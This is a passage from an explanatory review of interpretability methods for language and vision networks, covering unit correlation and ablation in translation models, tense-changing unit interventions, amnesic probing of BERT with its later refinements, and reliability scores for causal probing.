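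Correlation succeeded here partly because it was measured between networks, so it picks up anything that training repeatedly produces, whereas class selectivity relates a unit to one label that the researcher has chosen. Removing 50 units at once also helps with duplicates, which have nearly the same correlations with outside units and so tend to be ranked close together and removed together. But units at the bottom of the ranking may just be noisy or seldom active, which would explain both their poor matches and their small effect. A comparison with units of similar activity would have made the result more convincing.

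Many of the top-ranked units tracked simple properties of the input. In the English–Spanish network, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance of one unit, and the identity of the current word accounted for 94% of the variance of another. The rankings also included units that researchers would be unlikely to design a probe for, such as one that responds to numbers only at the beginning of a sentence, as in a numbered list.

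Bau and colleagues then changed units instead of removing them. A unit in the English–Arabic network distinguished present from past tense, and its best match in a French network had a correlation of −0.69. (The sign does not matter, because one unit may fall where the other rises.) The best match in the networks that only copied English was much weaker, at −0.33, presumably because copying does not require knowledge of tense. To turn one tense into another, the researchers set a tense unit to

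μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average for the original tense, μ₂ its average for the tense they wanted and β a number they chose. With β = −1, for example, the unit takes its average value for the tense they wanted.

In the English–Spanish network, changing a single unit turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best setting lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. With five units, the success rate was 37% for switching between singular and plural and 21% for changing gender. These experiments are better evidence of what a unit represents than removal is, because a change of tense without much other damage supports a specific interpretation, while poor translations after a removal show only that the unit mattered for something.

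According to Leavitt and Morcos, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), another study of language, also found that removing selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones, in this case units selective for linguistic features. They contrast this with a study of a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language model, where removing the neuron had unclear effects. The 2018 paper also ranks units by their best correlation with a unit in another model.

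### Amnesic probing

Linear probes find properties in whole layers, so testing whether a network uses what a probe finds means removing directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations and then deleted the directions that the classifier used. For one direction w, the new activations are

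h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

This removes the part of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. A second classifier can usually still find the property along other directions, so the researchers repeated the procedure until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and checked how well it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

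Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly in the main experiment. The figure is high because the input included the word to predict. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
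| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries gave the clearest result. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, well above guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better after their removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model might use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries hurt predictions slightly more than removing random directions did (by about 0.6 points for the start of a phrase and 1.1 for the end), so even the last layer may use them when it has to rely on context.

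The drop from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions at random lowered accuracy to 12%. In the experiment with hidden words, the procedure for this property removed the whole layer, so targeted and random removal gave the same accuracy of 4.7%.

Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removing a property, and on that basis warn against drawing conclusions about behaviour from probes. The result for phrase boundaries justifies the warning, but the lack of correlation is weak evidence for it. It rests on six properties, and raw accuracy includes what a probe would score by always guessing the most common label. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy but improves on such guessing by only 7 points. Using this improvement instead of accuracy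 raises the rank correlation with damage from about zero to 0.77, calculated from the figures in the table. Ranking the properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the property.

To test whether they had removed only the intended property, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The retraining and the added labels could have improved predictions on their own, but the shortfall for grammatical relations suggests that the procedure had also removed much other information.

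More precise methods reduce this problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with mean projection, which removes the directions that separate the classes' average activations, and LEACE, which makes a property linearly unpredictable while changing the activations as little as possible. With the original procedure, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. This did not happen with either newer method, and giving the labels back restored more of the lost performance than it did with the original. Like the original, both methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so if the removal is done in the middle of the network, the model's non-linear layers may still be able to use what is left.

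### What removal can get wrong

A weak effect from removing one unit is poor evidence that a network does not use what the unit represents, because other units may hold the same information. Some training methods encourage this duplication. With dropout, for example, a network does better if it keeps several copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues found that digit networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until they had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off in training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing one of these channels hurt performance on any single class much less. The layer may still hold the same information about beds or waterfalls, but spread over more channels.

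Unnatural activations cause the opposite error. The next layer still receives some value from a removed unit, and if that value never occurs in normal operation, the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because rectified units often output exactly zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth. Its average is 1, a value it never produces. Setting it to 0 leaves nine images unaffected, but setting it to 1 means that for all ten images the later layers receive a value they have never received from that unit.

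Removing a property from a whole layer can also damage other properties. In real text, a word's position is related to its grammatical function, so deleting one will disturb the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful non-linear methods remove a property more completely but may do more of this damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the loss of that property.

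*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns this trade-off into a score. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the property it targets. Selectivity, which has nothing to do with class selectivity here, measures how little it changes the predictions of a probe for some other property. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

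An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

### Searching with statistics, testing with interventions

Ablation cannot replace correlation and mutual information, because there are too many combinations of units to remove. Finding duplicates requires removing at least two units together, and the 98,304 units of GPT2-medium form 4.8 billion pairs. Correlation can narrow the search, since duplicate units will be highly correlated. Recent studies therefore tend to use a statistical measure to pick candidates and an intervention to test them. The knockout study did this with mutual information, Nandan and colleagues did it for the universal units of GPT2-small, and Karl Li did it to check whether matching features of sparse autoencoders had matching effects.

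*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses probes in a similar way, to guide changes to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M while the models run. It compares its method with three earlier ones on several sets of grammatical tests and reports perfect completeness, along with the highest reliability on nearly all of them. It calculates the scores with separate validation probes, so the method cannot score well just by changing the output of the probe that guided it. But the researcher also chooses the validation probes, and if part of the property survives in a form that they cannot detect but a later layer can use, completeness will be too high. A model whose behavior stays the same may then appear not to use the property at all.
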